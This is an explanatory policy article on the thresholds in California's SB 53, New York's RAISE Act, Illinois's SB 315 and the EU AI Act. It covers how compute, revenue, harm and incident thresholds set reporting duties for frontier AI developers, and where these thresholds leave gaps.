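# Fixed thresholds in AI laws that impose standing reporting duties

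## Standing reporting duties and the thresholds they contain

Frontier AI laws regulate the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude. Three American states have one. California passed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025. New York has the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act), which a March 2026 amendment repealed and rewrote. Illinois followed with Senate Bill 315 (SB 315), which its governor signed on 6 July 2026. The European Union's AI Act, a much broader statute, contains comparable duties for what it calls general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. The United States has no federal equivalent. *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, a late-2026 overview by the lawyer Tam, describes several bipartisan bills in Congress, none of them yet law, and an administration that prefers voluntary safeguards.

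Under all four laws, companies must routinely assess their models and report on them, even before any official has found a model to be dangerous. All four also use fixed numbers or conditions to define which companies, risks and events they cover.

### Who must report, and what

Whether these laws apply to a model depends on how much arithmetic goes into it. Training a model means repeatedly adjusting billions of numerical parameters, called weights, to improve its outputs. Each adjustment takes many small calculations called floating-point operations, or FLOPs. A FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. Training compute is the total number of these operations used in training, not the number performed per second.

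California defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. If 100,000 chips each performed 10^15 operations a second without pause, they would reach that total in about eleven and a half days.

A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or begun to. A large frontier developer is one that, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy in an archive of AI legislation, contains the full text of the law. The amended New York text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeats California's definitions almost word for word. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm summary, reports that the Illinois definitions follow them closely.

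In California, every frontier developer, regardless of revenue, must publish a short transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The basic version covers only a contact mechanism, the release date, supported languages, intended uses, and restrictions on use. Every frontier developer must also report critical safety incidents to the state and must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, the statutory term for dangers above a certain scale.

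Large frontier developers must also write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document that sets out under ten headings how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk. They must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Their public transparency reports must summarise their risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. Every three months, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models inside the company. The state receives these summaries and the incident reports in confidence, and they are exempt from California's public records law.

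New York and Illinois vary this template. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident in New York, compared with 15 days in California. New York also requires large developers to file an ownership statement and pay a share of the regulator's costs. Of the three states, only Illinois requires an annual audit by an independent third party. California and Illinois protect employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risk, but New York's law has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

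Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), assess and mitigate the systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model against theft and tampering. The Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, but the regulator may also weigh other criteria (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*).

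| Law | Main duties | Applies from | Who receives reports and enforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Framework; transparency reports; three-monthly summaries on internal use; incident reports within 15 days | 1 January 2026 | Office of Emergency Services; Attorney General (up to $1 million per violation) |
| New York, RAISE Act | As California, but incident reports within 72 hours; ownership statement every two years | 1 January 2027 | Office within the Department of Financial Services; Attorney General (up to $1 million, then $3 million) |
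| Illinois, SB 315 | Framework; transparency reports; incident reports within 72 hours; yearly ownership statement; yearly independent audit | 1 January 2027 for ownership statements and whistleblower duties; 1 January 2028 for frameworks and audits | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General (penalties as New York) |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Model evaluation; risk assessment and mitigation; serious-incident reports; cybersecurity | 2 August 2025; enforcement powers from 2 August 2026 | European Commission, through its AI Office |

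### Standing duties and triggers

A standing duty is a legal duty that applies continuously or recurs on a schedule, whether or not anyone has found a danger. For example, California's SB 53 requires large developers to submit a summary every three months, even if nothing has gone wrong and the Office of Emergency Services suspects nothing. SB 53 lets the developer specify another reasonable interval, while New York's version requires the regulator to agree to any other interval.

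A trigger is an event or measurement that must occur before a duty or a power takes effect. For example, in November 2026 California's Government Operations Agency recommended that state officials be able to order the emergency shutdown of a model. They could do so only with compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or of a serious risk that humans would lose control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays a report by the Anadolu news agency. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds a further condition, that the company has refused to contain the system itself. The legislature would have to enact the recommendation.

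Current laws mix standing and triggered duties. The framework and the three-monthly summary are standing duties. A transparency report is due when a model is released, but the company chooses the release date, which does not indicate whether the model is dangerous. The duty to report a critical safety incident has a true trigger, since it applies only after a listed kind of event has happened.

Most of these duties are "trigger-independent", though the legislators did not use that phrase. SB 53's opening findings refer to transparency and to reporting that gives government and the public "timely and accurate information".

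### Why legislators chose this design

The reasoning goes back to September 2024, when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter California bill. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) reports that critics had objected to the bill's new liability for harms, its requirement that developers build in a shutdown mechanism, and its identity checks on cloud computing customers. Newsom then asked three academic and policy leaders for advice, which led to the California Report of June 2025.

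Bommasani and colleagues start from an "evidence dilemma", a term they take from an international scientific review of AI safety. A government that acts early, on thin evidence, may impose useless or unnecessary measures, but one that waits for strong evidence may find that capabilities have jumped and mitigation is no longer possible. Experts give little help in choosing because they disagree about how soon harm could come. The report records that some think the danger from AI-enabled biological attacks and loss of control is decades away, while others think societal-scale harm could come within months.

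They propose policy that generates evidence. Most of the information about a frontier model is held by the company that built it, and companies disclose it unevenly. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2024 index of 14 major developers whose average scores for openness were 31% on how they mitigate risks and 15% on what their models do once released. A rule that applied only after proof of danger would depend on information the government lacks, so a reporting rule requires companies to provide that information first. Bommasani and colleagues also argue that reporting is fairly inexpensive because companies already produce much of the material for their own use.

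They make the same argument for incident reporting. A good system, they write, lets regulators discover new sources of risk without specifying beforehand which harms to look for.

Bommasani and colleagues support this with history, chiefly that of the oil industry. Researchers at ExxonMobil projected future warming with an accuracy of 63% to 83% while the company publicly treated such projections as speculative. Bommasani and colleagues say they do not attribute the same motives to AI companies, but they conclude that when an industry holds the research, outsiders need a right to see it and some means of checking it, which they sum up as "trust but verify".

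The legislature took up much of this. SB 53's findings mention the report by name, and *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), which Newsom issued in September, says the law built on the report's recommendations. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a thirteen-author Carnegie Endowment report, gives the same account of the law's purpose, which is to produce evidence for later policy. Its lead writer, Scott Singer, was also a lead writer of the California Report, so this is better read as a statement of intent than as an outside endorsement. Outside support includes the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow.

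Some objections to the design do not concern thresholds. Some scholars warn of "transparency washing", in which companies disclose a great deal and change nothing. Others who commented on the draft of the California Report doubted that the state had the technical staff to use what it received. Bommasani and colleagues accept part of this criticism. They say that disclosure is often insufficient without verification, and they cite evidence of low compliance even with mandatory reporting of adverse reactions to vaccines.

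### Three kinds of threshold

The California Report defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity with a fixed value and treats whatever passes that value differently. Bommasani and colleagues consider thresholds necessary but imperfect, because most risks vary continuously while a threshold applies at a single point. The frontier AI laws use three kinds of threshold, which serve quite different purposes.

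A coverage threshold determines which models or companies a law applies to. In the state laws, training compute above 10^26 operations triggers the basic duties: transparency reports, incident reports and the ban on false statements. Revenue above $500 million adds the framework, the risk summaries and, in Illinois, the audit. The penalty clauses in SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply only to large frontier developers, those above the revenue threshold, so a smaller company must report a critical safety incident but faces no civil penalty under those clauses if it does not. In the EU, the 10^25 threshold triggers all of Article 55.

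A harm threshold decides which risks count as catastrophic. The state laws set it at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of a listed kind. The threshold determines which risks a framework must address, assessments must cover and a developer must not misdescribe, but crossing it does not directly oblige anyone to act. A company would not breach the law by leaving out of its framework a danger that could kill at most 40 people. The EU's AI Act instead defines systemic risk by a model's reach and its effects on matters such as public health and safety, without specifying a number of deaths or a sum of money.

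An incident threshold is the set of conditions that an event must meet before a developer has to report it. California and New York list the same four kinds of critical safety incident. Developers must report an incident of any kind within 15 days in California or 72 hours in New York, and a separate 24-hour deadline applies to warning a suitable authority when someone's life is at imminent risk. Two of the four kinds refer to catastrophic risk, so changing the number of deaths or dollars in the harm threshold would change what companies must report as well as what they must plan for.

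Developers also set their own thresholds, since each framework must explain how the company decides that a model is capable enough to pose a catastrophic risk. The statutes specify no figure for these thresholds.

### The argument against fixed thresholds

Put the reason for standing duties next to the thresholds and an objection appears. It has three premises.

1. Danger from AI may not arrive at a point that anyone can identify in time, which is why legislators preferred standing duties to triggers.
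2. The standing duties in these laws apply only beyond fixed points: an amount of compute, a sum of revenue, a number of casualties or dollars.
3. Danger may develop short of those points, and the laws may then miss what legislators wrote them to catch.

The California Report gives the reasoning for the claim about identifiable points, and the text of the statutes establishes the claim about fixed points. Neither premise settles the disputed question of whether danger will develop where the duties don't apply. A threshold might cover every model worth worrying about if it is set low enough or updated promptly.

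California's legislators acknowledged this difficulty in the findings of SB 53. They wrote that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may come to pose significant catastrophic risk, and that new legislation may then be necessary. They left these models out for now to avoid burdening companies behind the frontier. A critic can read these findings as an admission that the gap is real. A defender can reply that a coverage threshold is meant to pick out the developers most likely to encounter the danger first and best able to pay for looking for it, not to mark where danger begins. On that view, a threshold can use quantities that a company can usually estimate before training starts, whereas a trigger has to detect the danger itself.

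That reply fits the compute and revenue thresholds better than the incident threshold, because a model's compute and a company's revenue can be known while the danger is still unknown. The incident threshold concerns something that has already happened, often something the developer already knows about, so the question is whether a company that has seen a warning sign must tell the state.

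## The training-compute threshold

Training compute is attractive as a coverage threshold because a company can count the operations in a training run before anyone knows what the finished model can do. All four laws use it. The American and European thresholds differ in how high they are, which operations count, and whether a company or an official can dispute the result.

### What California counts

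SB 53's threshold of more than 10^26 operations applies to foundation models and counts both integer and floating-point operations, according to the copy of the law on CounselStack, a legal database. A foundation model is trained on a broad data set, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinct tasks. The law would not cover a model that only predicts how proteins fold, however much compute its developer used.

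The total adds the compute from the first training run to the compute the developer uses later to change the model in a material way, including by fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specialised set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a scoring system grades the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

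Suppose a company trains a base model with 8 × 10^25 operations and spends another 0.2 × 10^25 on fine-tuning it to follow instructions. The total is 8.2 × 10^25, so this isn't a frontier model. Six months later the company puts the same model through reinforcement learning on programming problems, which takes 2.5 × 10^25 operations. The sum is now

8 × 10^25 + 0.2 × 10^25 + 2.5 × 10^25 = 1.07 × 10^26

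and the model is a frontier model, although no single stage reached the threshold. When the company releases the new version, it owes a transparency report.

The company's own status can change earlier than that, because SB 53's definition of a frontier developer includes compute that a person "has used, or intends to use". If the company planned the reinforcement learning from the start, it became a frontier developer on the first day of the base run. If it decided on the reinforcement learning later, it became one when it began the run that would take the total past 10^26.

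Heim and Koessler (2024), who defend compute thresholds, recommended in *Training Compute Thresholds* counting only pre-training, the first large run. They noted that the research linking compute to performance had measured only pre-training, and that fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the pre-training compute. The largest share they knew of, apart from one small robotics model, was 14%. Developers also fine-tune the same model repeatedly, so if fine-tuning counted, every version would need a new measurement.

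At 14%, the base run in the example would have reached only 9.1 × 10^25. But reinforcement learning has grown since 2024. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives pre-training compute as an example of a proxy that went wrong, because reinforcement learning and the compute used to run finished models have both become relatively more important. California's wider count accounts better for the growth in reinforcement learning, but, as Heim and Koessler foresaw, it requires a developer to keep a running total for as long as it continues training the model.

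### Who can check the total

A developer usually knows early how much compute a training run will use. Large runs use tens of thousands of chips and cost millions of dollars, so companies have good reason to estimate the compute in advance, as Heim and Koessler note. They can estimate it from the hardware. An Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, performs up to 312 trillion operations a second, or 1.9 × 10^20 in a week, so a run of 10^26 operations would take about 10,000 of these chips a year. They can also estimate it from the model's design, because the total is typically proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training examples, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

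Outsiders rarely have either set of numbers. Epoch AI, a research organisation that maintains a database of AI models, estimates a model's training compute from published details where it can, and otherwise from the model's scores on standard tests. When it tried the test-score method on models whose true compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Qwen-2.5 72B, a Chinese model, had used 7.9 × 10^24 operations, but the method gave 1.5 × 10^25, which would wrongly put it above the EU's threshold. For Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in 2025, Epoch AI's plausible range runs from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, so outsiders could not tell whether it was a frontier model under California's definition. According to the notes to the wider database, even estimates labelled "confident" may be off by a factor of three, and "speculative" ones by a factor of thirty.

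SB 53 does little to help state officials check a developer's compute estimate, because a transparency report need not include a compute figure. A developer that estimates its model's training compute at 9 × 10^25 operations, below the threshold, files nothing for that model, so officials have no document to question.

Heim and Koessler count external verifiability among the advantages of compute, since a cloud company that rents out the chips can confirm how much a customer used without seeing the model's design. To use this advantage, a law would have to place a duty on cloud companies, but the reporting duties in SB 53 fall on developers. The legislature was aware of the difficulty. According to the law firm Goodwin, California's Department of Technology must consider "external verifiability" in its yearly review of the definitions.

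### The European presumption

A provider has at most two weeks to notify the European Commission once its model passes 10^25 operations, or once it learns that the model will, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. In the notification, the provider may argue that the model poses no systemic risk, either because it is less capable than the most advanced models or for some other reason.

The provider bears the burden of proof. Under the official wording on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the Commission must reject arguments that the provider has not sufficiently substantiated. An objection doesn't suspend the duties. If the Commission accepts it, the duties end when it notifies the provider. If the Commission rejects it, they apply from the moment the model passed the threshold.

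The Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact equal those of the most advanced models. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. SB 53's definition doesn't let officials make exceptions for particular models, so a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier model even if it is weak, and one trained with fewer is not, even if it is strong.

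Designation makes the European threshold less rigid, but it works as a trigger, because a model below the threshold takes on the heavier duties only after an official finds that it matches the best models. The case for standing duties was that officials may lack the information to make such findings in time. The EU reduces this problem with a lower tier of duties, under which every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, including the computing resources used to train the model, that the AI Office can ask to see. As a rule of thumb, the Commission's guidelines count a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 operations and can generate language, or images or video from text. But providers that release their models under a free and open-source licence may be exempt from the documentation requirement unless the model already counts as posing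 systemic risk, so the Commission may know least about open models below the systemic-risk threshold.

European law also counts some operations that California's text does not mention. Recital 111 of the AI Act, which Heim and Koessler quote, adds together the compute for activities meant to improve a model before deployment, including synthetic data generation, in which a developer uses one model to write training material for another.

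The other difference concerns companies that modify someone else's model. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, such a company becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For a model that took 6 × 10^25 operations, the modifier would have to use more than 2 × 10^25. Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* describes a fallback for modifiers that cannot be expected to know or estimate the original figure. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gives the fallback thresholds as a third of 10^25 operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models.

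Oddly, a company that doesn't know how much compute was used to train a systemic-risk model becomes a provider at about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, while one that knows the figure was 6 × 10^25 can use six times as much before the duties apply. Both limits are far above ordinary practice if fine-tuning still takes around 1% of the original compute.

Some small modifications still matter for safety. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models while they are running, concludes that fine-tuning can defeat the safeguards inside a model, although controls on the hosting platform may survive. Removing a model's refusal to discuss pathogens takes little compute, so the one-third rule, which sensibly exempts thousands of harmless adaptations, exempts that change too.

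California's text is less clear about companies that modify another developer's model. If a company takes an open model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations and adds 10^25 of its own, the result still seems to be a frontier model. The company is probably not a frontier developer, because the definition depends on how much compute "the person has used". A regulator could argue that the original run counts toward the total no matter who carried it out.

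### How many models lie above each threshold

Epoch AI's mid-2025 list has 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25 operations. Epoch AI names 22 more that it believes fall below that level but cannot confidently rule out. Only two models have estimates above 10^26: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26. Several others, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no estimate because their developers disclosed too little.

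Epoch AI made these counts more than a year ago, when the numbers were rising quickly. GPT-4 was the first model above the 10^25 threshold, in March 2023, and developers announced about two more a month during 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*. When the EU's duties began to apply in August 2025, the threshold covered more than thirty models.

The American threshold may also come to cover many models. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) extrapolates trends in investment, hardware and the number of models, and projects around 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Its projection for 2027 ranges from about 10 models if investment stalls to about 80 if it booms. These figures leave out models that developers never announce, and count all the versions built on one training run as a single model, whereas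 SB 53 requires a transparency report for each substantially modified version.

### Capable models with little training compute

As more models cross the threshold, officials have more reports to read. A dangerous model below the threshold is a more serious problem, because these laws require no report on it.

Singer and Phillips-Robins gave a real case in October 2025. The latest models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, fell below 10^26 operations. Yet tests by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, indicated that they were far more vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaking than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. (Jailbreaking means talking a model out of its safeguards.)

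This is good evidence that a model below the threshold can have weak safeguards. It is weaker evidence of catastrophic risk, since a model without safeguards can do only as much damage as its abilities allow. Epoch AI's accuracy test bears more directly on ability. An earlier model, DeepSeek-v2, was trained with 1.0 × 10^24 operations, but the method's estimate from its test scores was 4.6 × 10^24. Some of that gap is probably noise, given the method's usual error. The rest suggests that the developer got unusually good performance out of its compute, which a threshold based on operations doesn't measure.

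GPT-5 may have fallen below California's threshold of 10^26 operations, although the law was plainly meant to cover its developer, OpenAI. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 used 6.4 × 10^25 operations and thinks GPT-5, the newer flagship released in August 2025, probably used less. But the GPT-4.5 estimate is imprecise, and doubling it would put that model above the threshold. Singer and Phillips-Robins, writing two months after GPT-5 came out, reported that outside analysts placed recent OpenAI models above the threshold.

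Each model's classification matters even when its developer is clearly a frontier developer. Under SB 53, a large developer's framework applies to its frontier models, and its quarterly summaries cover internal use of those models. If a company had an older model trained with more than 10^26 operations and a stronger, newer one trained with fewer, the law would require a risk assessment only of the older one.

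Distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher", can widen the gap much further. The student acquires much of the teacher's ability with a fraction of the training compute. Suppose training the teacher took 3 × 10^26 operations and training the student takes 2 × 10^24. SB 53 counts modifications to "a preceding foundation model", but the student is a separate model with its own weights, so the natural reading counts only the 2 × 10^24. Recital 111 of the EU AI Act would add the operations used to generate the teacher's outputs, but it does not mention the far larger number used to train the teacher.

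New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, covered models distilled from a frontier model, according to the National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). It defined distillation as any supervised learning technique that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with "similar or equivalent capabilities". A distilled model counted only if the compute to produce it cost more than $5 million. A developer that used the large model to grade the small one during reinforcement learning could have argued that this was not supervised learning. Someone would also have had to decide how close the capabilities had to be to count as similar.

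The original Act also set a cost test for large models, which had the opposite effect by narrowing coverage. A model made without distillation was covered only if it took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in compute to train. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that a run of 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million, assuming an optimistic rental price and excluding staff and earlier experiments. At that price, $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, so a model could exceed the compute threshold and still be exempt on cost. The student model in the earlier example would also have been exempt on cost, since its 2 × 10^24 operations would have cost about $1.4 million. Heim and Koessler also cite research finding that the number of operations a dollar buys from AI chips doubles roughly every 2.1 years. After one doubling, $100 million would buy about 2.9 × 10^26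 operations. A fixed cost threshold therefore covers fewer models of a given size each year, regardless of their capabilities.

New York dropped both the cost test and the distillation clause when it rewrote the Act to use California's definitions, which contain neither. In January 2026, the National Law Review had expected the distillation clause to survive the amendments, which Hochul had negotiated to bring the Act into line with California's law. The cost test would have excluded some large models, and the distillation clause was the only provision in any of the three state laws aimed at small models with large models' abilities.

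The last hard case involves no further training. A developer can let a finished model reason for longer before answering, sample many answers and keep the best, or connect it to tools such as a web browser and a program that runs code. All of this happens at inference, when people use the model, so it adds nothing to the training total. Ansari reviewed the EU AI Act, the 2023 American executive order (since revoked) and the United Kingdom's non-statutory code, and found that none imposes any duty based on inference. SB 53's definition doesn't mention it either.

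Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can raise performance as much as a fivefold to twentyfold increase in training compute would. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations would then perform like one trained with between 10^26 and 4 × 10^26. The estimates cover particular techniques, so a given model may not get the full gain. Developers also often use reinforcement learning to teach a model to reason at length or use tools. California counts the operations used in that training, but the resulting gain in ability can be equivalent to many times that much compute.

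Developers could exploit some of this on purpose. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), Pistillo and Villalobos identified four ways a company could build a highly capable model while staying under a compute threshold: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of other models, expanding a model, and using far more compute than usual for inference. They offered the list to help fix thresholds, which they still valued as an easy way to identify systems that may be dangerous.

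### The defence of compute as a filter

Most of these cases would not surprise the threshold's defenders. Heim and Koessler call training compute "a very crude proxy for risk". They reason that compute correlates with loss (the measure of error that training reduces), loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk. Each correlation is imperfect, and the last depends heavily on things outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well society can absorb an attack.

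They defend the threshold as an initial filter, which removes the great majority of models that are very unlikely to cause large-scale harm and directs attention to the rest. Closer examination, mainly through capability tests, then determines which safeguards a model needs. They compare this with American environmental regulators, who check whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before they carry out a full risk assessment, and with the EU's Digital Services Act, which imposes extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union. A filter needs a measure that is easy to obtain and available early. Capability tests come too late, because they require a model to test, and some precautions, such as securing the weights against theft, have to be in place during training.

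The cruder the proxy, the lighter and more reversible the duties attached to it should be. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) similarly argues that compute should not feed directly into high-stakes decisions, and approves of the EU's AI Act for mostly respecting this. California's law also meets this standard fairly comfortably. Crossing 10^26 operations obliges a company to publish a short report and notify the state of certain incidents, but doesn't prohibit a release or prescribe a safeguard.

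The best-known critic is the computer scientist Sara Hooker. In a 2024 paper quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), she called the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Heim and Koessler replied that she had neglected the function of thresholds and misdescribed the regulations that use them. But the two sides hold similar views on the quality of compute as a proxy for risk, and Heim and Koessler cite Hooker when they call it crude. They disagree about whether a crude filter still does more good than harm, which depends on the kind of mistake it makes.

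If the filter catches a harmless model, the provider has to do some paperwork, and in the EU it can ask for an exemption. The proportion rule handles that mistake well, but it doesn't help when the filter misses a dangerous model, because the American states have no second filter for models below 10^26 operations. A screening level for a contaminant is useful if lower concentrations are safe, which regulators can check with toxicology. A compute threshold similarly depends on capability staying roughly in step with compute. Heim and Koessler accept that some low-compute models could be dangerous, and leave those partly to other kinds of regulation. Liability and criminal law also apply to models of any size, but mostly after harm has occurred.

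In 2024 they expected the link between compute and risk to loosen gradually, if it loosened at all. The evidence since then is less favorable to their view. Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning have moved part of a model's ability out of the pre-training run that they wanted regulators to measure, and algorithms need less compute each year to reach the same result. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) models a future of diminishing returns to scale, in which developers with modest resources come close to the frontier, and concludes that restricting total compute may not keep frontier capabilities from becoming ubiquitous. That conclusion mainly concerns policies that try to keep powerful AI scarce, which SB 53 does not attempt. It still poses a narrower problem for a reporting law, because the companies above the threshold would make up a shrinking share of those with the relevant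 capabilities.

Even so, few of these critics would scrap the threshold. Ansari thinks training thresholds are necessary but insufficient, and wants them used as a pre-screen alongside rules that apply while a model is running. The evidence seems to support this view. The threshold is a defensible way to choose which companies to question first, but its defenders have no good answer for a capable model that never reaches it.

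Heim and Koessler wrote that if compute became a worse guide to risk, regulators could combine it with a second measure, such as capability tests to identify the most able models or user numbers to identify the most widely used. California's legislators added developer revenue as a second measure, but they used it to decide which frontier developers carry the heavier duties, so it doesn't cover any model that the compute threshold misses.

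## The revenue threshold

A frontier developer has the heavier duties if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. AGORA's copy of SB 53 defines an affiliate as any person that, directly or through intermediaries, controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it.

Gross revenue is income before costs, so a company that loses money every year can still count as large. The definition doesn't limit revenue to AI products or to sales in California. Suppose a laboratory has annual revenue of $30 million and belongs to a supermarket chain that had $12 billion in revenue last year. The laboratory becomes a large frontier developer the day it starts training a frontier model. If the chain held only a minority stake, the laboratory's status would depend on whether that stake gave the chain control, a term SB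 53 does not define.

### Duties on each side of $500 million

California and New York divide the duties in almost the same way, and Illinois adds an audit.

| Duty | Frontier developer at or below $500 million | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency report at release | Basic facts about the model | Basic facts plus summaries of risk assessments |
| Critical safety incidents | Must report | Must report |
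| False statements | May not make them about catastrophic risk | Also may not make them about following its own framework |
| Published frontier AI framework | No | Yes, and must follow it |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | No | Every three months, unless on another schedule |
| Employees who raise concerns (California) | No retaliation | No retaliation, plus an anonymous internal channel |
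| Disclosure filing (New York) | No | At least every two years |
| Independent audit (Illinois) | No | Every year |

A developer with less than $500 million in revenue has to report only when it releases a model or an incident occurs, so one that trains a frontier model and uses it only internally has no scheduled reports to send the state.

California's SB 53 treats smaller developers lightly, except in its rules on employees. Any frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must tell the staff who handle safety incidents about their rights, either by a permanent notice or in writing once a year. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, and the court can order the company to stop retaliating and to pay the employee's legal fees. These lawsuits are the law's most direct means of enforcement against smaller developers, because its main civil penalties apply only to large ones.

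### From $100 million to $500 million

The vetoed SB 1047 had no revenue test. It covered models that took 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. SB 53, as it stood on 8 July 2025, defined a "large developer" by compute alone, as any company that had trained a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations.

The revenue figure came from Anthropic, which the bill would regulate. *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), which Anthropic published on 7 July, proposed limiting transparency rules to the largest developers. As examples of a cutoff, it suggested annual revenue on the order of $100 million, or research and development or capital spending on the order of $1 billion. Anthropic said it had discussed these figures internally, and it invited start-ups to comment.

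Nine days later, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection held a hearing on the bill. Its staff analysis, *SB 53* (2025), records that the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, had agreed to add a revenue test of $100 million to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups, and credits the figure to Anthropic. The amendment adopted the revenue part of Anthropic's suggestion but not the spending part. It also removed a draft finding that a threshold of 10^26 operations captured only developers spending hundreds of millions of dollars. That finding was already doubtful, given Heim and Koessler's 2024 estimate that a run of that size would cost about $70 million in compute.

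By September the threshold had risen to $500 million. A second analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), written for a hearing on 11 September, lists the increase among changes made "to address opposition concerns" but doesn't identify which group asked for it. Two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill outright, and several others opposed it unless the legislature amended it further.

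In September the legislature also added affiliates' revenue to the test and created a lower tier of duties for developers below the threshold. In July the test had counted only the developer's own revenue, and a developer below the threshold had no duties. A small frontier developer with revenue of $60 million would have had no duties under the July version but now owes a basic transparency report and incident reports. A mid-sized one with $300 million would have had the full set of duties in July but now has only these basic ones.

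New York adopted California's $500 million figure in its March 2026 amendment. *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that the amendment replaced a compute-based definition of a large developer with a revenue test identical to California's, and that closer alignment may make it easier for large developers to comply in both states. That is a sensible reason for the two states to use the same number, but it doesn't justify choosing $500 million. The record of SB 53 contains no reason for that figure either, beyond the wish to meet objections.

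### Companies the threshold misses

A laboratory could raise $5 billion from investors, train a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and sell nothing. Investment isn't revenue, so the laboratory would stay in the lower tier however much it spent. If it used the model only for its own research, it wouldn't have to publish a framework or summarise the risks of that use for the state. Yet a laboratory with no customers is the developer most likely to keep a powerful model in-house, and the Assembly committee justified the summaries in its September analysis by saying that the most serious risks may emerge well before a model's release.

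A spending test would cover a laboratory that spends heavily on AI but falls below the revenue threshold. In a June 2026 policy framework written mainly for the US federal government, Anthropic (2026) proposed covering developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthropic raised its earlier revenue figure to the level in state law, adjusted it for inflation, and kept the spending test, which California left out.

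The proposal would still exclude a laboratory that spends $600 million a year and earns little, though that budget would pay for several runs of 10^26 operations at Heim and Koessler's price. Because the proposal counts only revenue from AI, it would also exclude the supermarket chain's laboratory unless that laboratory spent more than $1 billion.

SB 53 doesn't state whether "gross revenues" includes donations and grants, which American charities usually record as revenue in their accounts. If it does, a non-profit developer that received a single gift of $600 million could become a large developer for one year and drop back the next. A charity can't avoid the threshold by placing its sales in a company it controls, because the affiliate rule counts that company's revenue too.

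The amended New York law mostly excludes governments. The text from the New York State Senate limits "person" to individuals, companies and other nongovernmental bodies, so a government agency that trained its own model would have no duties. A company owned by a foreign state is a harder case, because the definition names corporations but a lawyer could argue that state ownership makes the company governmental. Even if the law covers the company, the state's own income probably doesn't count toward the threshold, because an affiliate must also be a "person". A state-backed laboratory with a large public budget and few sales could then stay below $500 million indefinitely.

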